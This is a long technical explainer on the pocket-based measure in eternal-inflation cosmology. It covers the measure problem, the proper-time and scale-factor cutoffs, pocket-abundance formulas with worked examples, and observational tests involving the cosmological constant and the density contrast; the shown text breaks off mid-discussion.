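# The pocket-based measure: counting universes and observers in the inflationary multiverse

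## Why do probabilities in an infinite multiverse depend on how one counts?

In cosmology, a measure is a rule for assigning definite probabilities when the events being compared are infinite in number. Cosmologists need one because inflation, the leading account of what set off the big bang, tends to produce infinitely many universes, each infinite in extent, so every possible observation occurs infinitely often. In 2006, Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues proposed the pocket-based measure in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse*. It counts universes by type and weights each type by the observers it produces. Rival measures give different probabilities for the same physics, and nobody has yet derived the right one from first principles.

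### Eternal inflation, pockets and vacua

Inflation is a burst of accelerated expansion. It requires a false vacuum, a state in which a field's energy density is high and cannot fall quickly. This state has negative pressure, which in Einstein's equations produces repulsive gravity, so the region grows exponentially. The growth is usually measured in e-folds, each of which expands lengths by a factor of e (about 2.72) and volumes by e^3 (about 20). When the false vacuum decays, its energy turns into hot matter and radiation. After this step, called thermalization, the region evolves as in the standard big bang model.

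The false vacuum decays randomly, like a radioactive element, so the chance that a given spot is still inflating shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. But the false vacuum also expands, and in any workable model it expands much faster than it decays. In his 1999 talk *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, the physicist Alan Guth illustrates the result with a strip of false vacuum that triples in length at each step while a third of it decays. After one step, two stretches remain, each as long as the original, and after two steps there are four. This is called eternal inflation, because the accelerated expansion ends in some places but never everywhere, and new universes keep forming.

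A similar calculation applies when the field rolls slowly down a slope instead of being stuck. Quantum fluctuations jolt the field up or down as it rolls. If a region starts at the field value where a typical jolt during one e-fold is as large as the distance the field rolls, it grows during that e-fold into about 20 regions of the original size. In each of them, the field has a 15.9% chance of ending up higher than it started. On average, about 3.2 of these regions are further from the end of inflation than the original region was, so the volume at or above the starting value has more than tripled.

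Guth calls the regions where inflation has ended pocket universes, or pockets. Those that form by vacuum decay are also called bubbles. Each pocket is infinite when seen from inside, even if the whole process began in a finite patch. An outside observer sees a finite region that grows forever. An inhabitant naturally measures time from the surface on which inflation ended, which has no edge, and so sees the outsider's endless growth in time as endless space.

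Different pockets can settle into different vacua. A vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of the fields, with its own constants of nature and vacuum energy. Vacuum energy is the energy of empty space, which enters Einstein's equations as the cosmological constant. String theory, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, seems to have a vast "landscape" of vacua; Garriga and colleagues speak of googols (a googol is 10^100). Fields pass from one vacuum to another by quantum tunnelling. A small bubble of the new vacuum appears inside the old one and expands, and eternal inflation leaves unlimited time for even the rarest transition. All of this is conjecture built on better-tested physics. Janssen (2026) cautions in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that no experiment has confirmed string theory, and that the multiverse does not follow from it with mathematical rigour.

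If there were only a few vacua, we could identify ours with a handful of measurements, and the theory would then fix every other constant. This strategy fails if there are googols of vacua, because many look almost exactly like ours and differ only slightly in their constants. The theory might still give the probability of measuring a given value, defined as the fraction of all observers in the multiverse who measure it.

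Cosmologists already use probability for quantities that they can measure only once. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel, 2011) gives the example of the broadest ripples in the cosmic microwave background, the cooled radiation left over from the big bang. Inflation predicts their strength only statistically, and we have only one sky to observe. Guth argues that a single measurement can still test a theory whenever the theory makes a strong prediction. If the theory gives a result odds of one in a million, seeing that result should surprise us as much as 20 heads in a row.

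### The formula and what it assumes

Garriga and colleagues start from an expression for the probability that an observer finds the constants to have the values X:

P_obs(X) ∝ P(X) n_obs(X)

Here P(X) is the fraction of all thermalized volume in which the constants have the values X, and n_obs(X) is the number of observers per unit of that volume. Suppose, in a made-up finite case, that 90% of the volume has constants of type A and one observer per unit, while the other 10% has constants of type B and 18 observers per unit. Multiplying P by n_obs gives 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, so two thirds of observers are in type B regions. Using this result to predict our own measurements requires assuming typicality, which in Freivogel's version means that we are equally likely to be anywhere in the multiverse that fits our data.

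P(X) is supposed to be calculated from the theory of how inflation populates the vacua. It is sometimes called a prior, which is misleading because a prior in ordinary data fitting expresses what a researcher believes before seeing the data. A list of vacua is not enough to determine P(X), because a common kind of vacuum might fill very little space. *Counting AdS Vacua* (2025) estimates how the number of vacua grows as the cosmological constant approaches zero, but leaves converting that count into a probability for the observed value as part of the measure problem.

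### Infinity divided by infinity

In a finite universe, however large, the formula would be enough to determine the probabilities. In eternal inflation, the volumes with constants of type A and type B are both infinite, and so are the numbers of observers of each kind. The ratio of these numbers is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined without a rule for calculating it.

The whole numbers illustrate the problem, because the fraction of them that are odd depends on the order in which they are counted. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the odd fraction of the first N entries approaches one half as N grows. If the list instead runs 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, with two even numbers after each odd one, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the odd fraction approaches one third. Guth uses an ordering with two odd numbers before each even one and gets two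 thirds.

Most people would insist that the natural order for whole numbers is by size, but pockets have no such natural order. Observers can disagree about the order in which pockets form, which would otherwise be the obvious choice. The events that began any two pockets are too far apart in space for a signal to connect them, and relativity allows the order of such events to differ between observers.

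So cosmologists impose a cutoff, a limit that leaves a finite number of things to count, and afterwards remove it by taking a limit. In the global version they begin with a finite patch of inflating space and follow a spray of freely falling paths out of it. Each path carries a clock that starts at zero on the patch. They count every event that happens before the clocks reach some time t_c, and then let t_c go to infinity:

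p(A)/p(B) = limit, as t_c → ∞, of n(A, t_c)/n(B, t_c)

where n(A, t_c) is the number of events of type A before the cutoff. The answer has one attractive property. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, show that it does not depend on the starting patch, at least if tunnelling can lead from any inflating vacuum to any other. It does depend on the clocks.

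Probabilities still depend on the choice of cutoff when the cutoff is very late, because the volume grows exponentially. If volume grows as e^(3t), with t in e-folds, then one e-fold before the cutoff time t_c it was smaller by a factor of e^3, or about 20. About 95% of the volume present at the cutoff therefore arose in the last e-fold, whether t_c is 100 or 10^100. In most of physics, the dependence would fade as the cutoff moved later. If volume grew as the cube of time, for example, the share added in the last unit of time would be roughly 3/t_c, which shrinks toward zero, so it would hardly matter how one drew the edge.

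Almost everything counted therefore lies close to the cutoff, so the shape of the cutoff determines the result. For example, if pockets of types A and B thermalize in equal volumes under one cutoff, each type has a 50% share. Moving the cutoff half an e-fold later wherever type A forms multiplies the count for A by e^1.5, about 4.5, and raises A's share to 82%. If both cutoffs are then moved later by the same amount, A's share stays at 82%.

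Guth isolated the difficulty with a toy model in which 2^n pockets form at step n. Each pocket lasts for a very long time T, and its inhabitants are spread evenly over its history. If one counts all inhabitants who live before a cutoff time, they live on average only a step or so after their pocket's birth, since most pockets have only just formed. If one counts all the inhabitants of every pocket that forms before the cutoff, including those who live after it, the average is T/2. Guth admitted that he did not know how to choose between the two counts. Perhaps one of them is a mistake, or perhaps the question has no answer. The cutoff could also be part of the physical theory. Two cutoffs would then give two theories, each consistent, and only observation could distinguish them.

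### Two clocks and the youngness paradox

Observation can at least eliminate some candidates. The two main global cutoffs differ only in the clock. The proper-time cutoff uses proper time, τ, the time shown by an ordinary clock carried along each path. The scale-factor cutoff uses scale-factor time, which measures how much space has expanded along the path. If a is the factor by which lengths have grown since the starting patch, then

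t = ln a, or equivalently dt = H dτ

where H is the local expansion rate. One unit of scale-factor time is one e-fold. De Simone and colleagues give a picture of this: scatter dust evenly over the starting patch, let it drift along with the expansion, and stop counting wherever its density first drops below a fixed level. Both clocks belong to a continuous family. Garriga and colleagues write it as dt = H^(1−β) dτ, with β = 1 for proper time and β = 0 for scale-factor time, and no law of physics picks out a value of β.

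Proper time fails badly, even though it looks like the more natural choice. In proper time, the vacuum with the highest energy expands fastest, soon outgrows all the others, and adds to their volume through its decays. Volumes of every kind therefore grow as e^(3H_max τ), where H_max is the expansion rate of that vacuum. Observers who appear a time Δτ after their pocket thermalizes are counted only if thermalization happened before τ_c − Δτ, when there was less volume by a factor of e^(3H_max Δτ). The count of observers who take longer to appear is therefore exponentially smaller.

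How strongly the proper-time cutoff penalizes observers who evolve later depends on H_max. In the string landscape, H_max could plausibly be near the Planck scale, roughly one e-fold per 5 × 10^−44 seconds. A billion years contains about 6 × 10^59 such intervals, so observers who evolve a billion years faster than we did have about exp(10^60) times more volume available to them. Life may well be unlikely to evolve that quickly, but unless the odds against it are worse than exp(10^60) to one, the fast observers overwhelmingly outnumber us. They would measure a microwave background of 2.9 kelvin, the temperature it had a billion years ago, whereas we measure 2.73 kelvin. This is the youngness paradox, and it is hard to see it as anything but a refutation of the proper-time cutoff.

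Lowering the energy does not help much, because H_max is in an exponent. Guth assumes a lower energy scale, with a time constant of 10^−37 seconds, and still finds that the number of pockets multiplies by exp(10^37) every second. This implies that, given only that our universe is old enough to contain us, the probability that it is even one second older than necessary is about exp(−10^37), so no civilization in the visible universe should be even one second more advanced than ours. Guth remarks that this might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but finds it more plausible that the counting is wrong. Andrei Linde and collaborators have tried to repair the proper-time cutoff, but Freivogel reports being unable to extract from their work a simple, well-defined version that agrees with observation.

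The same sum in scale-factor time gives a very different result. Volume now grows as e^(γt), with γ just below 3. It would be exactly 3 but for the steady loss of space to terminal vacua, those with zero or negative energy, in which inflation cannot restart. The advantage of the faster observers is again exponential in the head start, but the head start is now in e-folds, and over the last billion years the universe has expanded by only about 6%, or 0.06 of an e-fold. Since the temperature of the background falls in proportion as lengths grow, De Simone and colleagues can write the volume available to observers who see 2.73 kelvin, relative to those who see 2.9, as

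(2.73/2.9)^3 ≈ 0.8

A bias towards youth remains, but it is too small to detect in a single measurement of the temperature. Replacing one reasonable clock with another has changed the answer from exp(10^60) to about 1.2.

This counts strongly against proper time but only weakly in favour of scale-factor time, which has its own problems. When matter collapses into galaxies, the freely falling paths cross, and one event can then have several scale-factor times. De Simone and colleagues count the event if it lies on any path that has not yet reached the cutoff. Freivogel objects that the scale-factor time here and now then depends on the details of how such paths move around our galaxy, which seems the wrong sort of thing for cosmic probabilities to depend on. Other measures use no global clock. They include the pocket-based measure and measures that count only events within a causal patch,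 the region in causal contact with a single path.

### An open problem

According to Freivogel, either the ratio of infinite counts is ill-defined, as general relativity combined with ordinary quantum theory would suggest, or a full theory of quantum gravity defines it. Physicists should be able to use string theory to decide between these possibilities, but they do not yet have an exact description of eternal inflation within it.

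Some recent papers do not treat the problem as urgent. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that it "has not been fully solved" but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. That is easier to accept for the models the paper studies, where every region ends in the same vacuum, than for a landscape of different vacua. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), which compares universes with different physics, warns that results can depend extremely strongly on the cutoff, and adopts the scale-factor cutoff so that the calculation can proceed.

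*Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (Guleryuz, 2026) gives an example in which the counting rule determines whether a model respects a conjectured upper limit on how many e-folds inflation can last. The paper considers what share of the thermalized volume inflated for longer than the limit allows. As long as inflation is not eternal, the scale-factor cutoff agrees with a rule that keeps only histories in which inflation eventually stops everywhere. Once inflation is eternal, the share approaches 100% under the scale-factor cutoff, but under the other rule it falls towards zero as the permitted number of e-folds increases.

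Others are trying to avoid counting by volume. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) obtain probabilities by conditioning a quantum state on what an observer knows. These probabilities include no factor for global volume, so the youngness paradox does not arise. But to reach a realistic cosmology, they have to make several unproven assumptions about quantum gravity, including that empty, accelerating space never produces Boltzmann brains, which are observers formed by random fluctuation. Janssen's introduction, dated June 2026, still describes the measure problem as unsolved.

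## How does the pocket-based measure count universes and observers?

The pocket-based measure grew out of a method that avoids comparing pockets. In 1998 Vilenkin, in *Unambiguous Probabilities in an Eternally Inflating Universe*, considered constants that depend on a slowly varying field, so that every pocket contains regions with every possible value. All pockets are then statistically alike, so studying one is enough. The method takes a sphere on the surface where inflation ended in that pocket and finds the fraction of its volume that has each value as the radius grows without limit. This calculation doesn't require choosing a time variable. It also barely changes the ordinary predictions of inflation, whereas Linde and collaborators had found that, with a proper-time cutoff, observers could typically see density fluctuations much larger than the standard ones.

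The method fails when the alternatives are separate vacua. If inflating walls keep two vacua apart, each pocket contains only one of them, and a sphere inside it can't be used to measure how common the other is. Vilenkin thought that comparing the two infinite volumes was "inherently ambiguous".

In 2001 Garriga and Vilenkin tried to make the comparison anyway, in *A prescription for probabilities in eternal inflation*. They imagined point-like markers that appear at a constant rate wherever the field is at the top of its potential and then drift with the expansion. The abundance of a pocket type is the fraction of markers that end up in it, which amounts to the share of comoving volume that ends up there. Comoving volume is volume traced back to the starting surface, so a region keeps the same comoving volume as it expands.

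By 2006 both physicists had turned against this rule. With Schwartz-Perlov and Winitzki, they pointed out that when a potential has two peaks, the rule's answer depends on the peak at which one starts. The rule also gives zero probability to every vacuum that can decay, because all the comoving volume eventually leaves it. Our own vacuum could be one of these, since its energy seems to be slightly positive.

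### Counting pockets by size

The 2006 rule counts pockets instead of volume. Follow a spray of freely falling paths from a starting surface, and trace each pocket they enter back to that surface. Aguirre, Gratton and Johnson, in *Hurdles for Recent Measures in Eternal Inflation*, liken the resulting images to coloured shadows, with one colour for each vacuum. There are infinitely many shadows, most of them minute, because a pocket that forms later has a smaller comoving size. The comoving horizon cutoff counts only pockets above a comoving size ε and then lets ε go to zero:

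p_j = limit, as ε → 0, of N_j(>ε) / N(>ε)

To calculate this, Garriga and colleagues start with f_j(t), the fraction of comoving volume in vacuum j at time t. (This is not the observer weight, for which the same letter is customary.) Tunnelling moves volume between vacua:

df_j/dt = Σ_i (κ_ji f_i − κ_ij f_j)

Here κ_ij is the probability per unit time that an observer in vacuum j passes into vacuum i. In scale-factor time, it is the probability per e-fold. Nothing leaves a terminal vacuum, so those rates are zero. With all the rates collected in a matrix M, the equation becomes df/dt = Mf. At late times its solution has the form

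f(t) ≈ f^(0) + s e^(−qt)

The constant f^(0) is the comoving volume that ends up in terminal vacua. The other term describes the approach to that end state, and it is all that remains for the vacua still inflating, since the rest of the solution decays faster. The comoving volumes of the inflating vacua therefore settle into fixed proportions, given by the vector s, while their total shrinks at the rate q. Here −q is the nonzero eigenvalue of M closest to zero, and s is its eigenvector. Physical volume still grows, as e^((3−q)t).

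The next step converts volume into a number of pockets. The wall of a new bubble moves outward at nearly the speed of light, but the space around it expands exponentially, so the wall can only ever cover a limited comoving distance. A pocket that forms in vacuum α at time t ends up with a comoving radius of e^(−t)/H_α, where H_α is the expansion rate of the parent vacuum. Dividing the comoving volume converted during a short interval dt by the volume of one pocket gives the number of new pockets:

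dN_jα = (3/4π) H_α^3 e^(3t) κ_jα s_α e^(−qt) dt

A pocket is larger than ε only if it formed before t = −ln(εH_α). Adding up the pockets formed until then, and summing over parent vacua, gives

N_j ∝ ε^(−(3−q)) Σ_α H_α^q κ_jα s_α

The count becomes infinite as ε goes to zero, but the factor responsible is the same for every type and cancels from the ratios. What remains is the pocket abundance:

p_j ∝ Σ_α H_α^q κ_jα s_α

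Each parent vacuum contributes in proportion to the comoving volume it holds and the rate at which it decays into j. The factor H_α^q is the net result of two much larger, opposing effects. Suppose q is 0.03 and one parent expands ten times as fast as another. Each of the faster parent's pockets has a thousandth of the comoving volume, so the same converted volume makes a thousand times as many. But these pockets also fall below the size limit 2.3 e-folds sooner, which cuts their number by a factor of about 933 and leaves the faster parent with 7% more pockets.

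The derivation uses scale-factor time, but the rule does not depend on that choice, because a pocket has the same comoving size whichever clock one uses. The starting state does not matter either. It determines how much volume enters the slowest-decaying part of the solution, which multiplies all the counts equally, and pockets formed before the proportions settle are a vanishing share of the total. Vilenkin extends this argument to the starting surface in his 2006 review, *A measure of the multiverse*. Within a small enough patch, any smooth change of the surface rescales all the tiny shadows by the same factor, just as choosing a different ε would.

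For these results, Garriga and colleagues assume that the inflating vacua do not split into groups with no tunnelling between them, that any transition between two inflating vacua can also run backwards, and that some vacua decay into terminal ones. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, then guarantees that q is a single positive number and that every inflating vacuum has a positive share in s. Backward transitions are plausible because a bubble of high-energy vacuum can form inside a low-energy one, though usually at a far lower rate than the reverse. If the landscape splits into groups, each group has its own set of probabilities.

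The calculation also leaves out collisions between bubbles and the short adjustment after a path crosses a bubble wall. Vilenkin expects it to be accurate only up to factors of order one.

### A worked chain of vacua

If a single false vacuum decays directly into several terminal vacua, pocket abundances are simply proportional to the decay rates, and the 2001 rule agrees. The rules diverge once there is an inflating vacuum in between:

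A ← F → I → B

The false vacuum F decays either into the terminal vacuum A or into an intermediate vacuum I, which also inflates and decays into the terminal vacuum B. Suppose the decay probabilities per e-fold are κ_AF = 0.01, κ_IF = 0.02 and κ_BI = 0.06, and F expands ten times as fast as I.

F loses comoving volume at a rate of 0.03 and I at a rate of 0.06, so the slower decay of F sets q = 0.03. In the long run I holds a fixed multiple r of the volume in F. For I to shrink in step with F, its gains minus its losses must satisfy 0.02 − 0.06r = −0.03r, which gives r = 2/3. The abundance formula then gives

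p_A/p_B = 10^0.03 × 0.01 / (0.06 × 2/3) ≈ 0.27

Under the 2001 rule, if everything starts in F, a third of the comoving volume goes to A and two thirds to I, all of which ends up in B, so the ratio of A to B is 0.5. The new rule gives B more weight because the volume turning into B at any moment left F some time ago, when F held more comoving volume. With these rates, the delay doubles the flow into B relative to that into A. The new rule also counts type-I pockets, which are twice as common as type-A pockets and which the 2001 rule gives no weight.

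If κ_BI drops to 0.02, I decays more slowly than F. The volume in F relative to I falls by a factor of e every 100 e-folds, and so does the ratio of new A pockets to new B pockets. The latest pockets dominate the count, so p_A/p_B goes to zero. The older ratio stays at 0.5 because everything in I still eventually ends up in B. Garriga and colleagues think zero better represents the actual distribution, since every I pocket keeps producing B pockets long after F has almost disappeared.

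The ratio is exactly zero only because the arrow from F to I runs one way, which violates the assumption of reversible transitions. Suppose that I can also tunnel back to F, with a small probability c = 0.0001 per e-fold. F then never dies out relative to I, because I keeps replenishing it. If F holds a multiple r of the volume in I, and both now shrink at a rate of about 0.02, then c − 0.03r = −0.02r, so r = 0.01. The ratio p_A/p_B becomes roughly 0.01 × 0.01/0.02, or 0.005. The general result for small c, when F decays faster than I, is

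p_A/p_B ≈ (H_F/H_I)^q × c κ_AF / [κ_BI (κ_AF + κ_IF − κ_BI)]

This follows from an expansion in the appendix to the 2006 paper. The formula printed after the expansion omits the final −κ_BI, apparently by mistake, and would give a ratio of about 0.0017. In both versions the abundance of A is proportional to c, so how common A is depends on a transition that happens about once in 10,000 e-folds. Such backward transitions could be far rarer in a realistic landscape.

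### Counting with random paths

Shortly after Garriga and colleagues submitted their paper, Easther, Lim and Martin obtained the same abundances with a different procedure in *Counting Pockets with World Lines in Eternal Inflation*. They pick a finite number of random points in an inflating region and follow a path from each until it reaches a pocket where inflation has ended. If several paths end in the same pocket, they keep only one. They then let the number of paths go to infinity.

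Discarding the duplicates changes the probabilities. For example, a field might start at the top of a symmetric hill. On one side it rolls straight down into a vacuum, and on the other it reaches a plateau where inflation continues before ending in a second vacuum. Half the paths go each way, so counting all of them gives each vacuum a probability of one half, as the 2001 rule would. But the plateau produces many more pockets. If the field cannot climb back up, the share of pockets reached from the plateau approaches 100% once the duplicates are discarded. This matches the zero in the chain above.

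Easther and colleagues also simulated a version in which the field on the plateau has a 10% chance at each step of jumping back to the top. About 80% of pockets then came from the plateau. The result was the same whether they spread the starting points evenly or crowded them towards one side, because paths that start close together mostly end in the same pockets, and each pocket is counted only once.

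In a note added to the 2006 paper, Garriga and colleagues argue that the two procedures always give identical ratios. The abundance formula suggests why. The number of pockets larger than ε grows as ε^(−(3−q)) for every type, so all types have the same mix of sizes. A random path's chance of hitting a pocket depends on the pocket's size, so sampling with paths does not favour any type. The equivalence requires terminal vacua because, as Aguirre and colleagues note, the random-path procedure is ill-defined without them.

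For a landscape with no terminal vacua, Vanchurin and Vilenkin propose another definition in *Eternal observers and bubble abundances in the landscape*. They define the abundance of a pocket type as how often a single endless path enters a pocket of that type. This definition again agrees with the comoving horizon cutoff. With only two vacua, the path has to alternate between them, so each has an abundance of one half.

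### Weighting pockets by their observers

The second step weights each type of pocket by the number of observers in a standard volume, since every pocket is infinite inside. The choice of volume must allow a fair comparison between pockets that expand at different rates. Setting the volumes equal at a fixed time after formation seems arbitrary, because a different time would give different ratios.

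Garriga and colleagues use the fact that all bubbles start out alike. Just after a bubble forms, the curvature of space dominates its expansion, and lengths grow in proportion to time, whatever the vacuum inside. They make the reference volumes equal during this early stage and then let each grow with its own pocket. If H_j is the expansion rate when slow-roll inflation begins inside the pocket, and Z_j is the factor by which lengths grow from then on, the reference length becomes Z_j/H_j. The observer weight is therefore

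f_j ∝ (Z_j/H_j)^3 n_j

where n_j is the number of observers per unit of physical volume. This number includes everyone who ever lives in the region, past, present and future. One can evaluate the weight at any time, because the growth of the volume and the dilution of n_j cancel. The reference length is also the pocket's radius of curvature, which its inhabitants could in principle measure. Because of the factor Z_j^3, one extra e-fold of inflation inside a pocket raises its weight about twentyfold, with consequences for what the measure predicts.

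The probability of observing type j is then proportional to p_j f_j. Vilenkin later amended the observer weight in *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* to deal with Boltzmann brains.

Garriga and colleagues considered and rejected two simpler ways of combining the factors. One treats p_j as the fraction of volume in pockets of type j and multiplies it by the density of observers. But the density falls as a pocket expands while p_j stays fixed, so the answer depends on when one evaluates it. The other normalizes the observers in each pocket type to a total of one before multiplying by p_j. As a counterexample, they imagined a false vacuum that decays at equal rates into two kinds of bubble, one hospitable to observers and the other almost lethal. We should expect to find ourselves in the hospitable kind, but the normalization makes the two equally likely, which contradicts the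 premise that every observer in the reference class counts equally.

### Constants that vary within a pocket

Some constants may also vary from place to place inside a single pocket, as in Vilenkin's 1998 proposal. For these one needs to know how the values are distributed when slow-roll inflation begins, before different regions expand by different factors. Garriga and colleagues propose an answer that they call the ergodic conjecture. If S is the entropy of an inflating region the size of its horizon, the volume with a given value of the constants is proportional to

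H^(−2) e^S, with S = π/H^2

in units where the basic constants of gravity and quantum theory equal one. The region has about e^S microscopic quantum states, so the conjecture says roughly that random fluctuations take the fields through all of these states equally often. Values of the constants that go with a lower expansion rate allow more states and therefore fill more volume.

The formula follows from the standard equation for random field fluctuations if inflation never ends anywhere. It is also plausible for fields that fluctuate inside a false vacuum, because the wall of an expanding bubble sweeps through a representative sample of regions. Where the random motion of the field itself ends inflation, the argument for the formula is heuristic. The regions that fluctuate longest expand most, so they make up most of the final volume, and while they fluctuate they behave as if inflation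 had no end. The conjecture is that the same distribution still holds, at least approximately, when they stop fluctuating.

Even if that is right, the start of slow roll is defined only to an order of magnitude, and S appears in an exponent, so the numerical predictions can be very uncertain. Some conclusions still hold. In one example, the mass m of the field driving inflation varies, and both the entropy factor and the later expansion have the form exp(C/m), with C of order one. The distribution then peaks sharply at the smallest allowed mass, whatever the exact value of C.

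### Is the rule unique?

Garriga and colleagues say they cannot claim that their prescription is the only consistent one, though they hoped that careful study of the alternatives would leave only one. Garriga's talk *A measure for the multiverse?* gives three requirements for counting pockets: the result should not depend on the starting state or on the choice of coordinates, and it should be intuitively reasonable. Vilenkin concedes that giving every type of pocket the same abundance would satisfy the first two. In *Probabilities in the landscape*, he objects that a vacuum's probability would then not depend on how often its bubbles form. This objection is reasonable, but it appeals to intuition.

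Aguirre and colleagues suggest a variant that is harder to judge by intuition. It makes the size limit proportional to a function of the expansion rate, rather than the same for all pockets. If the limit is proportional to the parent vacuum's horizon size, 1/H_α, pockets from a fast-expanding parent no longer drop out of the count early, and the factor H_α^q in the abundance formula becomes H_α^3. Like the single limit, this rule needs no clock, does not depend on the starting state, and makes abundances proportional to decay rates when there is only one parent vacuum. But in the first version of the chain, it changes p_A/p_B from 0.27 to 250.

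## Do the pocket-based measure and its rivals fit what we observe?

Intuition does not settle which counting rule is right, so cosmologists test the rules against data. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008), in *Properties of the scale factor measure*, argue that agreement with observation is the only absolute requirement for a measure, because other reasonable-looking requirements may be mistaken. Three tests have mattered most for the pocket-based measure and its two main rivals, the scale-factor cutoff and the causal-patch measure. They concern the cosmological constant, the density variations in the early universe, and Boltzmann brains.

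The causal-patch measure counts only events in the part of spacetime that can be in causal contact with a single path, and averages over the histories that the path might have. Bousso and Freivogel, in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, define this region as a causal diamond, which contains every event that can receive a signal from an early event on the path and send one to a late event on it. The idea comes from black holes. If a star collapses into a black hole that later evaporates, a description of both the inside and the outside contains two copies of the star's quantum state, which quantum mechanics forbids. No observer can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if physics describes only what one observer can reach. But the measure's results depend on where the path starts, which the measure doesn't specify. It also has to exclude paths that enter a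 zero-energy vacuum and go on forever, because, as Freivogel notes, their patches can contain infinitely many observations.

### The cosmological constant

The observed cosmological constant, Λ, is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than theorists would expect. Steven Weinberg suggested an explanation that works only in a multiverse. Matter stops clumping into galaxies once Λ dominates the expansion, so regions where Λ exceeds about 500 times today's matter density should contain no galaxies or observers. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe*, explain why calculations of the expected Λ usually assume a flat prior, meaning that all values in the habitable range are equally common before one counts observers. This range is a tiny fraction of the values Λ could take, and a smooth prior barely changes over so small an interval.

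Given a flat prior, the pocket-based measure makes the probability of a value of Λ proportional to the fraction of matter that ever ends up in suitable galaxies. Considering only positive values, De Simone and colleagues find that the observed value lies between one and two standard deviations from the mean. Bousso and colleagues find it 3.5 standard deviations away, with typical values about 5,000 times larger than ours. The results seem to differ mainly because the two groups count different galaxies. De Simone and colleagues require a dark matter halo about as massive as the Milky Way's, and their fit gets worse if they include smaller halos.

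Both rivals make large values of Λ less likely, for a reason to do with timing. Λ takes over the expansion at a time of roughly τ_Λ = √(3/Λ), which is about 16 billion years for the observed value. In the pocket-based count, a larger Λ does no harm unless it takes over before galaxies form. In the causal-patch measure it does harm whenever it takes over before observers appear, because exponential expansion then carries most galaxies out of the patch. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the same expansion uses up e-folds and brings the cutoff forward. Bousso and colleagues give approximate formulas for the probability per logarithmic interval of Λ:

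causal patch: dP/d ln Λ ∝ Λ^(1/2) exp(−3τ_obs/τ_Λ)

scale factor: dP/d ln Λ ∝ Λ exp(−3τ_obs/τ_Λ)

Here τ_obs is the time at which observers live, about 13.7 billion years for us. With these numbers, a value ten times ours is roughly 25 times less likely than ours under the scale-factor cutoff and 80 times under the causal-patch measure.

Negative values of Λ complicate the comparison because a pocket with negative Λ eventually stops expanding and collapses, and nobody knows how long life could continue there. De Simone and colleagues try two assumptions. If observers can arise until the final crunch, the scale-factor cutoff gives most of the probability to negative values, and our value is just within two standard deviations of the mean. If observers can arise only until the expansion stops, our value is within one standard deviation. Under the pocket-based measure, the observed absolute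 value of Λ is a little more than one standard deviation from the mean. According to Bousso and colleagues, the causal-patch measure also gives negative values somewhat more probability than positive ones, but not enough to make our value surprising.

Bousso and colleagues traced a weakness in the scale-factor result to galaxies. Once matter has collapsed into a halo, the freely falling paths inside it stop spreading apart, so their scale-factor time almost stops. Under the original rule for such paths, if a halo forms before the cutoff, every observer who will ever live in it is counted. Later dilution then makes no difference, and the preferred Λ rises to between 10 and 10,000 times the observed value. In *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) accept the distinction between this local scale factor and one averaged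 over large regions, and switch to the average. They list several ways to define it and concede that none looks more plausible than the others. The version of the cutoff that fits well therefore still lacks a unique definition. In 2019 Vilenkin and Masaki Yamada proposed a related cutoff based on four-volume, the amount of spacetime that a small bundle of paths sweeps out. Four-volume keeps growing even where space contracts, and they found similar predictions for Λ.

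All of these calculations assume the flat prior, which might be wrong. If the prior were proportional to Λ instead, the observed value would be excluded at 99.9% confidence, according to Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin, in *Probabilities in the Bousso-Polchinski multiverse*. They calculated pocket abundances in a simplified model of the string landscape, in which each vacuum corresponds to a list of whole numbers n_a:

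Λ = Λ_bare + ½ Σ n_a² q_a²

Λ_bare is a negative constant, and the q_a are fixed step sizes. In an example with seven such numbers and about ten million vacua, the abundances spanned more than 300 orders of magnitude. The slowest-decaying vacuum dominates the inflating volume, and nearly all the others fill up only through a rare upward jump from it, followed by a series of decays. Two vacua with almost the same Λ can have very different lists of numbers, and the transition rates along the routes to them differ exponentially.

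Large differences in abundance between vacua could ruin the prediction for Λ. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin imagine a vacuum whose Λ is a million times ours and whose volume is 10^200 times that of any vacuum with a smaller positive Λ. Only about one part in 10^110 of its matter would end up in galaxies, but most observers would still live in this vacuum, each in an isolated galaxy surrounded by almost empty space. A huge number of habitable vacua might restore the prediction. If the abundances span 300 orders of magnitude, one can sort the vacua into 3,000 bins of similar abundance. With far more than 3,000 vacua in the habitable range of Λ, all otherwise like ours, each small interval of Λ could contain vacua from every bin, and the average abundance might then be about the same in every interval. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin stress that this condition is necessary but may not be sufficient.

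The scale-factor cutoff uses the same distribution of volume among vacua, so it has the same potential problem. The causal-patch measure can avoid this problem if the path starts in a high-energy vacuum, because the path can then reach the other vacua without a rare upward jump.

### The density contrast

The density contrast, Q, measures how much the density of the early universe varied from place to place. We observe a value of about 10^−5. Feldstein, Hall and Watari, in *Density Perturbations and the Cosmological Constant from Inflationary Landscapes*, take the habitable range to be roughly 10^−6 to 10^−4. Below that range, most clumps of gas cannot cool fast enough to form structured galaxies, and above it, galaxies are too crowded to provide a stable environment for life.

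The pocket-based measure has trouble explaining why Q is in the middle of this range. The observer weight contains the factor Z^3, so ten extra e-folds of inflation inside a pocket multiply its weight by e^30, about 10^13. This would be harmless if the amount of inflation had nothing to do with Q, but in typical models the same parameters determine both. For example, suppose the inflaton, the field that drives inflation, has energy density m²φ², and its mass m varies between vacua. Q is then roughly m in Planck units, and the maximum number of e-folds is roughly 1/Q. Ignoring numerical factors in the exponent, Feldstein and colleagues obtain

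P(Q) ∝ e^(1/Q) A(Q)

where A(Q) is the number of observers per unit volume. Reducing Q from 10^−5 to 10^−6 raises the exponential from e^(100,000) to e^(1,000,000).

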